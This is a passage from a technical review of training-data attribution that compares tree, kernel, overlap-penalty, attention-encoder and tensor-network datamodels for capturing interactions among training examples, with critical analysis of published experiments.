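The tree finds this interaction because each example also has an effect of its own. If the outcome were 1 when exactly one of the two examples was present and 0 otherwise, neither example would have an average effect on its own, so splitting on either one alone would not improve the tree's predictions. Simulations in *ProxySPEX* confirm that trees do badly on such functions. The evidence that real interactions are hierarchical comes from hiding words and image patches from trained models, not from removing training data.

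For the CIFAR-10 study, the researchers reused the 300,000 networks and their margins. They fitted trees for 60 test images, six from each class, and looked for the strongest interactions between two or three training images. If every training image in a set had the same label as the test image, they counted a negative coefficient in the exact expansion as redundancy and a positive one as complementarity. If any had a different label, they reversed the rule, because such images tend to lower the margin.

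The redundant images resemble the test image, while the complementary ones often contribute different features of the object. Some complementary sets combine images from different classes that together shape the decision boundary. The rule is only a heuristic. For one frog image, the top "complementary" pair was actually two redundant photos of birds, because strong higher-degree interactions had distorted the pair's coefficient.

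The exact expansion is prone to this problem. Its coefficient for a pair compares the outcomes of training on both images, on each one alone and on none, but every network in the study was trained on 25,000 images, so the coefficient is an extrapolation. It can be large even when removing the pair from the full training set has no non-additive effect, as with the three interchangeable sources in the first section.

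The study doesn't show that the trees improved on a linear fit, since it neither compares their accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear datamodel's nor removes the displayed pairs and retrains. The algorithm's reported advantage of about 15% to 25% over linear fits comes from the experiments with hidden words and image patches. Those experiments used at least 2n log₂n outcomes for n units, while the CIFAR-10 analysis used 300,000 networks for 50,000 images, or only 0.38n log₂n.

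With so many candidate pairs, chance alone can produce large estimates. If the margin has a standard deviation of 1 across networks, a pair's coefficient estimated from 300,000 networks has a standard error of 0.0018. Among 1.25 billion pairs with no interaction, the largest estimate would be about six standard errors from zero. At an inclusion probability of one half, the non-additive part is four times the coefficient, so a real interaction would need to be about 0.045 standard deviations of the margin to be distinguishable from chance in a search of all pairs. Hierarchy lowers this threshold by limiting the search to partners of images that a tree has already used.

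### Kernel surrogates for whole tasks

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, work with much larger units, so there are far fewer interactions. Their units are 25 blocks of arithmetic problems (300 pairs), 50 worked examples in a prompt (1,225 pairs) or 10 robot tasks (45 pairs). They also assume that the outcome is smooth, meaning that two subsets with nearly the same members lead to nearly the same result.

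They measure the similarity of two subsets S and S′ by

k(S, S′) = e^(−γd),

where d is the number of units in one subset but not the other. The predicted outcome for a new subset is Σ θᵢ k(Sᵢ, S), summed over the subsets Sᵢ with known outcomes. Kernel ridge regression chooses the coefficients θᵢ to fit those outcomes, with a penalty λ that discourages overly complicated functions.

Multiplying out the kernel shows how it treats interactions. Apart from a constant factor, it equals

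Σ r^|B| u_B u′_B, with r = tanh(γ/2), summing over all sets B of units,

where u_B is the product of the members' u values, again +1 or −1. Kernel regression therefore includes terms of every degree, but the penalty on a squared coefficient grows by a factor of 1/r for each additional unit in the term. At γ = 0.1, r is about 0.05, so the penalty is 20 times as heavy for a pair as for a single unit, and 400 times as heavy for a triple.

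Training a separate model on each subset would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the outcomes from a single trained model:

1. Compute the model's output and its gradient for every example.
2. Compress the gradients with a random projection.
3. For each subset, fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the compressed gradients.
4. Use the fitted weights to estimate the test loss.

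This treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their starting point. The average approximation error ranged from 0.4% to 2.4% across four kinds of task. Effects on the loss can still be non-additive because the logistic regression in step 3 has its own curvature. In the prompt experiments, which involve no training, the method linearises the output around the embedding of one reference prompt.

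### Where the kernel's advantage comes from

The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes on random subsets. Zhang and colleagues compute the score from the surrogate's prediction for each whole subset, so it can reflect interactions.

| Setting | Units | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 25 blocks of problems | 0.18 | 0.30 |
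| Modular quadratic function | 25 blocks of problems | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50 prompt examples | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip puzzles | 50 prompt examples | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot manipulation | 10 tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A small transformer learned the arithmetic, Qwen3-8B (a language model from Alibaba) answered the prompts, and a reinforcement-learning agent controlled the robot. Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain as a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out estimates. This is close to the 26% average relative improvement over the linear surrogate in this table, but the table measures accuracy on random subsets, not single removals.

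Better regularisation could explain part of this gain. For the arithmetic tasks, both surrogates were trained on 40 subsets and tested on 10. A linear function of 25 blocks has 26 unknowns, so fitting it to 40 outcomes without a strong penalty would be noisy even if the effects were exactly additive.

Interactions seem to have contributed little in the prompt experiments. Zhang and colleagues varied γ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and found stable performance. Each prompt contained four examples, so the distance between two prompts was at most eight. At the smallest γ, the kernel falls almost exactly linearly from 1 to 0.99992 over that distance, and distance is itself a linear function of which examples are included. The surrogate is therefore practically additive at that γ, yet it apparently works about as well as at larger values.

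The evidence for interactions is stronger in arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues trained the transformer on the quadratic function with ordinary gradient descent, the curvature of the loss kept rising and the linear surrogate's LDS eventually fell to 0.01, while the kernel surrogate still fitted the outcomes. Two training methods that limit curvature kept the linear surrogate's LDS fairly constant.

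The surrogates were also used to choose four examples for a prompt. The kernel surrogate reduced the loss from 0.20 to 0.16 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.02 on coin flips, an average reduction of 40%. On the robot tasks, it raised the reward from 13.1 to 18.8. The method scored each unit by the average prediction over all sampled subsets that contained it, then picked the units with the highest scores. This averages out the interactions before the selection, so the improvement doesn't come from choosing units that work well together.

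### How the weights of linear surrogates relate to influence functions

Zhang and colleagues also derive what a linear surrogate estimates when interactions exist. They treat each unit's weight in training as continuous and expand the outcome around the full training set, where every weight is 1. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the outcome with respect to unit i's weight, and let Hᵢⱼ be the second derivative for units i and j. If each unit enters a subset with probability p, the fitted weight is approximately

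wᵢ ≈ gᵢ − (1 − p) Σ Hᵢⱼ + ½(1 − 2p) Hᵢᵢ,

where the sum runs over all units j, including i. The approximation ignores third derivatives and the error from using a limited number of subsets.

The first term is the influence function, with the sign for adding weight. The other terms come from curvature, so linear surrogates and influence functions agree when the second derivatives are close to zero. The formula also reproduces the weights of the two toy models. When the model needs both examples, gᵢ is 1 and the cross-derivative is 1, which gives a weight of p. When either example is enough, gᵢ is 0 and the cross-derivative is −1, which gives a weight of 1 − p. At p = 0.9 these weights are 0.9 and 0.1, as found earlier.

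They checked the agreement on a logistic regression with 455 training examples from a breast-cancer dataset. The correlation with true individual effects was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.97 for influence functions. The surrogate learned from subsets of 430 examples, so p was about 0.95, which also makes the largest correction small.

### A penalty for overlap in pretraining data

*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a single kind of interaction to an additive score in order to predict which subsets of a pretraining corpus would produce the lowest loss on a given task.

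Let −uᵢ be the direction in which example i moves the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the test loss. If the loss curves upward by at most β in any direction, a step of size η along the sum of the −uᵢ lowers it by at least

η Σ g·uᵢ − ½βη² ‖Σ uᵢ‖².

The first part is additive. The squared length in the second part contains a term for each example and a term −βη² uᵢ·uⱼ for each pair. Examples that move the model in similar directions are therefore redundant, and examples that move it in opposite directions are complementary. The formula has the same structure as the target-side correction of Heo and colleagues, but it uses the maximum curvature β in every direction instead of the actual curvature.

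The interaction degree is 2, so the penalty can't describe redundancy that levels off. Suppose one copy raises the outcome by 1 and further copies add nothing. A penalty of 1 per pair gives the right answer for two copies, because 2 − 1 = 1. Three copies contain three pairs, so the prediction drops to 3 − 3 = 0, and four copies contain six pairs, so it drops to 4 − 6 = −2. An exact description also needs the positive triple term from the first section.

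Storing full parameter directions for a large corpus would take too much memory, so Min and colleagues replace each direction with 128 numbers that summarise the model's last hidden layer and its prediction errors near the end of the text. They split the penalty into components and choose the components' weights on development tasks.

The method was tested by retraining a language model with 50 million parameters on subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. Across five question-answering benchmarks, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.361 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the advantage remained when the model was retrained on 30 of the subsets with three seeds.

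Their controls help separate interactions from other improvements:

| Version | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Additive relevance scores | 0.086 |
| Relevance scores plus a size term for each example | 0.187 |
| Pair terms only | 0.246 |
| Pair similarities shuffled among pairs | 0.237 |
| Full method | 0.360 |

The size term is the squared length of an example's own vector, so the second version is still additive. The size term accounts for 0.101 of the total gain of 0.274 over relevance scores. The remaining 0.174 comes from the other geometric terms and is the better measure of what interactions contribute.

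The shuffled control keeps the same pair similarities but assigns them to the wrong pairs. The full method does clearly better than this control, which suggests that it matters which examples overlap. Yet the control still scores above the best additive version and almost as high as the pair terms alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from something simpler than overlap, such as the number of examples in a subset, which strongly affects any sum over pairs.

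The additive scores were also a weak starting point, with an average correlation half that of TracIn, so some of the improvement may come from correcting poor individual scores. A linear datamodel fitted to the same retraining outcomes would be a stronger baseline.

The benefit depends on how much data is missing. Min and colleagues measured this on SciQ:

| Share of data kept | Additive scores | Full method |
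|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 95% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The advantage disappears when only 1% of the data is removed, because a random 1% rarely includes both members of a given pair. MAGIC's high scores at 1% removal are consistent with this.

The best component weights vary between tasks. On SciQ, the correlation was 0.420 with weights tuned on SciQ and 0.333 with weights tuned on a logical-reasoning benchmark. On the logical-reasoning benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.470 with its own weights to 0.298 with the SciQ weights. Both lower correlations are still above TracIn's on the same tasks.

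Min and colleagues also used the method to choose pretraining data for a model with a billion parameters. After training on 25 billion tokens, its loss on unseen web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 for randomly chosen data and 2.955 for the best competing method. This comparison does not test the pair terms separately from the rest of the method.

### A text encoder that learns group effects

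Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, train a text encoder called AirRep to predict how useful a group of examples will be. The encoder converts the test example and each training example into lists of 384 numbers. The inner product of the two lists gives a similarity sᵢ for training example i, and the score for a group is the weighted average

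f(S) = Σ e^|sᵢ| sᵢ / Σ e^|sᵢ|.

This is a form of attention, in which examples with strongly positive or negative similarities count most.

To produce training data for the encoder, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples. They measured each model's loss on held-out examples and trained the encoder to rank the subsets by that loss. They excluded pairs of subsets with nearly equal losses, because noise could have determined their order. The fine-tuning took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and training the encoder took another five.

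They then fine-tuned the same language model on 100 new random subsets from each of four instruction datasets. AirRep's average LDS was 0.262, compared with 0.185 for LoGra, a version of influence functions that uses compressed gradients. An ablation separates the encoder from the attention:

| Version | Average LDS |
|---|---|
| Original text encoder, plain average | 0.077 |
| Trained encoder, plain average | 0.198 |
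| Trained encoder with attention | 0.262 |

A plain average ranks subsets of equal size in the same order as a sum, so the second version is additive. It already outperforms LoGra, and training the encoder accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement. The two trained versions also have different encoders, because Sun and colleagues trained the encoder and attention together. They found that attention led to better representations of single examples. Adding attention to LoGra or to the original encoder without further training helped only slightly.

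Even the final step from 0.198 to 0.262 may owe little to interactions. If m is the score of a typical group, the formula for f(S) can be rewritten exactly as

f(S) − m = Σ e^|sᵢ| (sᵢ − m) / Σ e^|sᵢ|.

The numerator is a sum of individual scores. If the similarities lie between −1 and 1, the denominator for 1,000 random examples has a standard deviation below 2% of its mean, so the ranking is nearly the same as an additive method's with different scores. With larger similarities, a few examples could dominate the denominator, which would strengthen the interactions.

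AirRep's attention weights also don't account for how similar the training examples are to one another, so they can't identify redundancy within a group. They treat two copies of an example the same as two unrelated examples with the same similarity to the test example. Sun and colleagues motivate attention with a more complex, higher-order influence formula, in which an example's weight does depend on how well its gradient aligns with those of the rest of the group.

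The random subsets provide little information about particular pairs either. Each contains 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, so two given examples appear together in about one subset in 10,000. The encoder can learn about redundancy only by generalising from other texts. It is also trained on the effect of including examples in small sets, not of removing them from the full set.

### Comparing the evidence

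| | *ProxySPEX* | Zhang and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One image | Block of problems, prompt example or robot task | One document | One instruction with its response |
| Retrainings used for fitting | 300,000, reused | None; gradient estimates for 40 or 80 subsets | Retrained subsets from development tasks, to set component weights | 10,000 |
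| Highest interaction degree | Set by tree depth; study shows pairs and triples | No limit, but heavier penalties at higher degrees | 2 | No fixed limit |
| Evidence | Pictures of interactions for some of the 60 test images | Rank correlation on random subsets | Rank correlation on retrained subsets | Rank correlation on 100 retrained subsets per dataset |
| Additive version compared with full version | No figure for CIFAR-10 | 0.18 to 0.76 for linear, 0.30 to 0.80 for kernel | 0.187 and 0.360 | 0.198 and 0.262 |

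Correlations in different columns aren't comparable because the tasks, units and subsets differ. The overlap penalty provides the clearest evidence that interactions improve predictions, because its controls include an additive version with the size term and a version with shuffled pairs.

Random subsets seldom leave out a whole cluster of redundant examples, so a more direct test would remove groups of similar examples from the full training set, as Heo and colleagues did. It would also compare each surrogate with the best additive fit to the same training runs.

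## A reasoning task whose answers need several data sources together

The overlap penalty in *GRASP* covers only pairs, and kernel surrogates penalise larger combinations more heavily than smaller ones. Neither suits an outcome that depends on many parts of the training data at once. In their tensor network datamodels, Heidari and colleagues instead assume that the outcome has a short formula built from products, however many parts interact. They tested this mainly on a reasoning task in which the model gives a wrong answer if any required part of the training data is missing.

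### Chains of shifts around a circle

The task uses the numbers 0 to 30, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 30. A relation is a fixed shift around the circle, and each relation has its own symbol. A query gives a starting number and three relations, and the answer is the number reached after applying all three. For example, if the starting number is 2 and the shifts are 4, 7 and 3, the steps lead to 6, 13 and 16, so the answer is 16. The symbols don't reveal the shifts, so the model has to learn each shift from training examples.

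The setting comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), where models had to combine two facts in a single step, but here the model writes down each intermediate number before continuing.

The largest version has 24 data sources and ten sequences of three relations. In each sequence, three optional sources cover each of two relations, and every model learns the third relation from background data. Sources for the same relation contain identical examples, and duplicates count only once, so these sources are perfectly redundant. Sources for different relations in a sequence are complementary.

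If a subset has no source for a relation, the researchers make that relation's symbol mean "no shift". They choose the shifts so that missing relations can't cancel out, which guarantees a wrong answer whenever a needed relation is missing.

A small transformer was trained from scratch on each subset. The target function is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct final number, averaged over all 31 starting numbers. Its values are nearly all-or-nothing. Models trained on three selected sources scored about −0.001 if those sources covered both relations, and about −11.5 if they didn't.

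### The outcome as a product

The four-source example from the discussion of the linear datamodeling score is a small version of this task. Sources 1 and 2 teach one relation, and sources 3 and 4 teach the other. Treating a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the outcome is

v = [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)] × [1 − (1 − z₃)(1 − z₄)].

Each bracket is 1 if the subset has at least one source for that relation. Multiplying everything out gives the exact expansion:

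v = z₁z₃ + z₁z₄ + z₂z₃ + z₂z₄ − z₁z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₄ − z₁z₃z₄ − z₂z₃z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The interaction degree is 4, and no term involves only one source. Removing any one source from the full set doesn't change the outcome, but removing both source 1 and source 2 changes it from 1 to 0. The entire effect of removing the pair is therefore non-additive.

With three sources for each of two relations, each bracket has three factors. The product is still short, but its expansion has 49 terms and degree 6. The decomposition by degree in the section on Fourier analysis shows how well simpler functions could predict the outcome on random halves of the sources. For the best function of each degree, the table gives the squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. It also gives the function's predicted effect of removing all three sources of one relation from the full set, where the true effect is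 −1.

| Highest degree | Coefficients for 24 sources | Lowest possible error | Predicted joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 25 | 0.60 | −0.66 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 301 | 0.19 | −0.94 |
| 3 (cubic) | 2,325 | 0.03 | −0.88 |
| 6 (exact) | 190,051 | 0 | −1 |

Interactions account for 60% of the variance, so no linear datamodel can fit well, even with unlimited training runs. A cubic function could fit closely, but it has more than twice as many coefficients as the experiment had training subsets.

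### Tensor rank

A tensor is a table that can have any number of dimensions. The outcomes for n sources fill a tensor with n dimensions and two positions along each, one for "present" and one for "absent". The tensor's rank is the smallest number of products, each with one factor per source, that add up to the whole table.

For four sources, the 16 outcomes also fit in an ordinary table:

| | Neither 3 nor 4 | Only 3 | Only 4 | Both 3 and 4 |
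|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither 1 nor 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Both 1 and 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we label both the rows and the columns 0, 1, 1, 1, every entry is its row label times its column label. A table with this property has rank 1, and a table that requires a sum of r such products has rank r. The rank depends on which sources are in the rows and which are in the columns. With sources 1 and 3 in the rows and sources 2 and 4 in the columns, the rank is 4, because each relation then has one source in the rows and one in the columns.

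CP rank (short for canonical polyadic) treats every source as a separate dimension. It is the smallest number R for which

v = Σ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂)…(αᵣₙ + βᵣₙzₙ), summing over r from 1 to R.

A model that requires all n sources has the outcome z₁z₂…zₙ, with degree n but CP rank 1. The four-source example has CP rank 4:

v = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) − (1 − z₃)(1 − z₄) + (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)(1 − z₄).

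### The theorem on degree and rank

Heidari and colleagues prove that degree and rank can differ widely. Suppose there are m questions, and the model answers question a correctly exactly when the training data include every source in a set Pₐ. Let v be the sum of positive weights cₐ over the questions answered correctly. Then

- the interaction degree is the size of the largest set Pₐ, and
- the CP rank is at most m, and exactly m if no two sets share a source.

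The degree can't be lower, because all the weights are positive, so the highest-degree terms never cancel. The rank is at most m because each question contributes one product. Requiring more sources per question can raise the degree but not this limit on the rank. Overlap between the sets can lower the rank. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ equals z₁(1 + z₂), which is one product.

A second theorem allows more than one source to supply the same fact. For one question, the degree is the total number of sources that supply any of the required facts. The CP rank is 2 to the power of the number of those facts that have more than one source. Adding a tenth source for a fact that already has nine increases the degree but leaves the rank unchanged. In the 24-source task, the degree is 6 and the CP rank is 4.

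### Two ways to fit a low-rank datamodel

The CP datamodel fits the sum of products directly. For 24 sources and rank 4, it has 2 × 24 × 4 = 192 parameters, about a thousandth as many as a general function of degree 6.

The other form is a tensor train. It puts the sources in a fixed order and gives each one two small matrices, one for when the source is present and one for when it is absent. The prediction is the product of the selected matrices. For the reasoning task, this product can track two numbers, one that is 1 if the current relation already has a source and one that is 1 if it doesn't. After the last source for a relation, only the "has a source" number carries over to the next relation.

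The tensor train needs a tally of only two numbers, however many relations there are, if the sources for each relation are next to each other in the order. The CP rank doubles with every relation that has redundant sources, so ten such relations would require 1,024 products. But the tensor train loses this advantage in a bad order, because its required size at any point doubles for each relation that has sources both before and after that point.

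*Exponential Machines* (Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets, 2016) used tensor trains to model interactions among input features, and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) used tensor networks to explain predictions. The 2026 work applies the same mathematics to training data.

Heidari and colleagues fit both forms by gradient descent on the squared error and use a held-out fifth of the measured subsets to choose the rank. For the tensor train, they also use the held-out subsets to choose between a random order and one based on which sources teach which relation. The method could therefore use information about redundancy that would often be unavailable for real data.

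### Random subsets and joint removals

The main experiment used up to 1,024 random subsets, or 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible ones. Each source had a 50% chance of inclusion. All the datamodels had the same correction for the number of sources in a subset. The test used another 256 random subsets.

In a separate test, each of 20 removals took the three sources that teach one relation out of the full set of 24. The last column gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted change in log probability. The other two give normalised error, which is 1 for a datamodel that always predicts the average.

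| Datamodel | Random subsets, 512 measured | Random subsets, 1,024 measured | Joint removal, 1,024 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.698 |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Sparse cubic | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

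On random subsets, both low-rank datamodels did better with 512 measured subsets than any other datamodel did with 1,024. The linear datamodel was near its theoretical limit of 0.60, so more training runs would hardly have improved it. The cubic fit was far from its limit of 0.03, which suggests that most of its error came from having too few subsets to estimate 2,325 coefficients.

The cubic fit had about half the linear datamodel's error on random subsets but a 41% larger error on joint removals. The sparse cubic fit, which keeps only a limited number of terms, had an even smaller error on random subsets but by far the largest on joint removals. Both cubic fits were less accurate on joint removals than a prediction based only on the number of sources, regardless of which ones are missing.

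The best cubic function would predict the joint effect quite well, so the fitted one's error probably comes from extrapolation. A joint removal leaves 21 sources, but only about one random subset in 7,200 has at least that many. On average, 335 of the cubic function's terms are nonzero in a random subset, compared with all 2,325 in the full set, so small errors in the coefficients can add up to a large error near the full set.

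The tensor train halved the linear datamodel's error on joint removals, but only when enough subsets had been measured. With 256 measured subsets, the tensor train's error was 2.614, slightly higher than the linear datamodel's 2.562, and the kernel had the lowest error at 2.077.

A low rank in theory also doesn't guarantee a good fit. A third form, which arranges the sources in a tree, had a normalised error of 0.766 on random subsets, higher than the linear datamodel's.

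Removing a single source has no effect in this task, but the linear datamodel still predicts some harm. Its error on single removals was 1.184, compared with 0.559 for the tensor train and 0.556 for the prediction based only on the number of sources.

### Finding interactions and choosing data

A smaller version of the task has 12 sources and three required relations, with two sources for each relation. Of the 220 sets of three sources, eight cover all three relations. Heidari and colleagues used each datamodel to rank the 220 sets by the strength of their predicted three-way interaction. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when those eight sets are at the top. With 160 new subsets measured, the tensor train scored 0.762 and the cubic fit 0.318. With only 48 or 64 new subsets, the cubic fit scored higher.

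Finding interactions more accurately didn't lead to better choices of training data. All of the cubic fit's top recommended sets of four sources covered the required relations, compared with 98% of the tensor train's. In the 24-source version with 1,024 measured subsets, the cubic, sparse cubic and kernel datamodels each selected a complete set of three sources for all ten sequences, while the tensor train did so for eight.

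The sparse cubic fit was therefore the worst at predicting joint removals but among the best at choosing sources. The two tests use subsets at opposite ends of the size range, since the recommended sets have three sources and the joint removals leave 21.

### Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on invented associations

A less artificial test used Qwen2-7B, a language model Alibaba released in 2024. The task comes from *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), in which Huang, Zhu and colleagues invented links between unrelated facts, such as a person's sport and a kind of music. They fine-tuned models on both facts for some fictitious people and on only the sport for others. The models tended to apply the link to the second group, even after training on only about four people with both facts for each pairing.

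Heidari and colleagues used five pairings of a sport with a kind of music. Each pairing had two optional sources of four documents each, one about the sport and one about the music, for ten sources in total. Every run also included 80 background documents. They fine-tuned the model 96 times, on 88 different subsets, and measured how well each datamodel predicted the outcomes for subsets it hadn't seen.

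| Datamodel | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 |
| Matched pairs | 0.556 |
| Quadratic | 0.565 |
| CP, one fit | 0.668 |
| CP, average of fits with ranks 3 to 6 | 0.734 |

The single CP fit explained 9 percentage points more of the variance than the linear datamodel. Its R² had a standard deviation of 0.084 across 15 splits of the subsets into fitting and test data, all of which used the same fine-tuned models. The result also depended on the starting point of the fit. When the researchers ran eight fits and selected one, the average R² was only 0.616.

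It isn't clear that the gain came from the expected interactions between each sport and its music, because the matched-pair datamodel focuses on those interactions and did no better than the linear one. The CP datamodel also wasn't more compact than the alternatives. At rank 5 with ten sources, it requires 100 numbers, compared with 56 for a quadratic function. But the fits did contain information about the pairings, since both the CP datamodel and a version of the quadratic one recovered four of the five expected pairs.

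### News classification

AG News is a collection of news articles in four categories. Heidari and colleagues divided its training articles into eight sources that differed in length, duplication, wrong labels and mix of categories. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on all 256 subsets of these sources. They did this for each combination of six adapter sizes (an adapter is the small set of added weights that the fine-tuning changes) and three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs.

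With 128 subsets measured, the median relative error in the sources' Shapley values was 0.329 for the tensor train, 0.337 for the kernel and 0.356 for the linear datamodel. KernelSHAP, a method designed to estimate Shapley values, had an error of 0.123. Across the full range of subset counts, polynomial and kernel datamodels did better than the low-rank ones. Estimating Shapley values is a weak test of interactions because the values average over them.

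They found much larger gains with a simple word-counting classifier and ten sources. The table gives the normalised error on subsets that weren't used to fit the datamodels.

| Subsets measured, out of 1,024 | Linear | Polynomial | Kernel | CP | Tensor train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.522 | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| 256 | 0.492 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| 512 | 0.479 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.041 |

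The way the researchers divided the data probably explains the large interactions. Each source contains articles from only one category, and each category has two or three sources. The classifier can learn a category from any one of its sources but not if all of them are missing, so sources in the same category are redundant, much like those in the reasoning task. Allowing any interactions at all produced most of the improvement over the linear datamodel. Once the researchers had measured a quarter of the subsets, low-rank datamodels had only a small absolute advantage over the kernel.

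### Interactions that change during training

In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with two to five operations. They split the problems of each length into two random halves, trained on all 256 subsets of the resulting eight sources, and measured accuracy every two passes through the data.

For problems with five operations, interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variance between subsets during training but only 22% at the end. The two halves of the five-operation data were complementary around the time the models learned to solve these problems, but redundant by the end of training. Whether two sets of examples are redundant can therefore depend on how long training lasts.

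### When models can't combine what they have learned

The theorem assumes that a model answers correctly whenever it has all the required sources. This approximation is reasonable for the main task, where the model writes out every step, but it can fail when a model has to answer immediately.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught language models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. The models could usually name the city where a person's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. They could answer directly when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar failure in small transformers trained from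 scratch. These models learned individual facts but couldn't use a fact as the second step of a chain unless they had seen it in that role during training.

In some cases, accuracy stays near chance whether the training data contains one source or both, so the sources show no interaction. A model may also fail to answer a question when the facts are in separate sources, even if it could answer it after training on a single document containing the same facts.

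### Few units and many training runs

The reasoning task has far fewer units than most attribution problems, but each of its 1,024 subsets still required a training run for every seed. The datamodel itself would stay manageable with more units, since a rank-4 CP datamodel has eight numbers per unit, or 400,000 for 50,000 images. Observing the interactions would be harder, because a random half of CIFAR-10 rarely leaves out a whole redundant cluster, whereas a random half of the sources leaves out all three sources for a given relation one time in eight. A tensor train would also require an order that puts redundant images near each other.

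The largest test used 500 worked examples in prompts rather than as training data. Each prompt contained four examples, and the outcome was the loss of a fixed language model. On school mathematics problems, with 800 prompts for fitting, the linear datamodel had an average error of 0.285, the tensor train 0.276 and the kernel 0.265.
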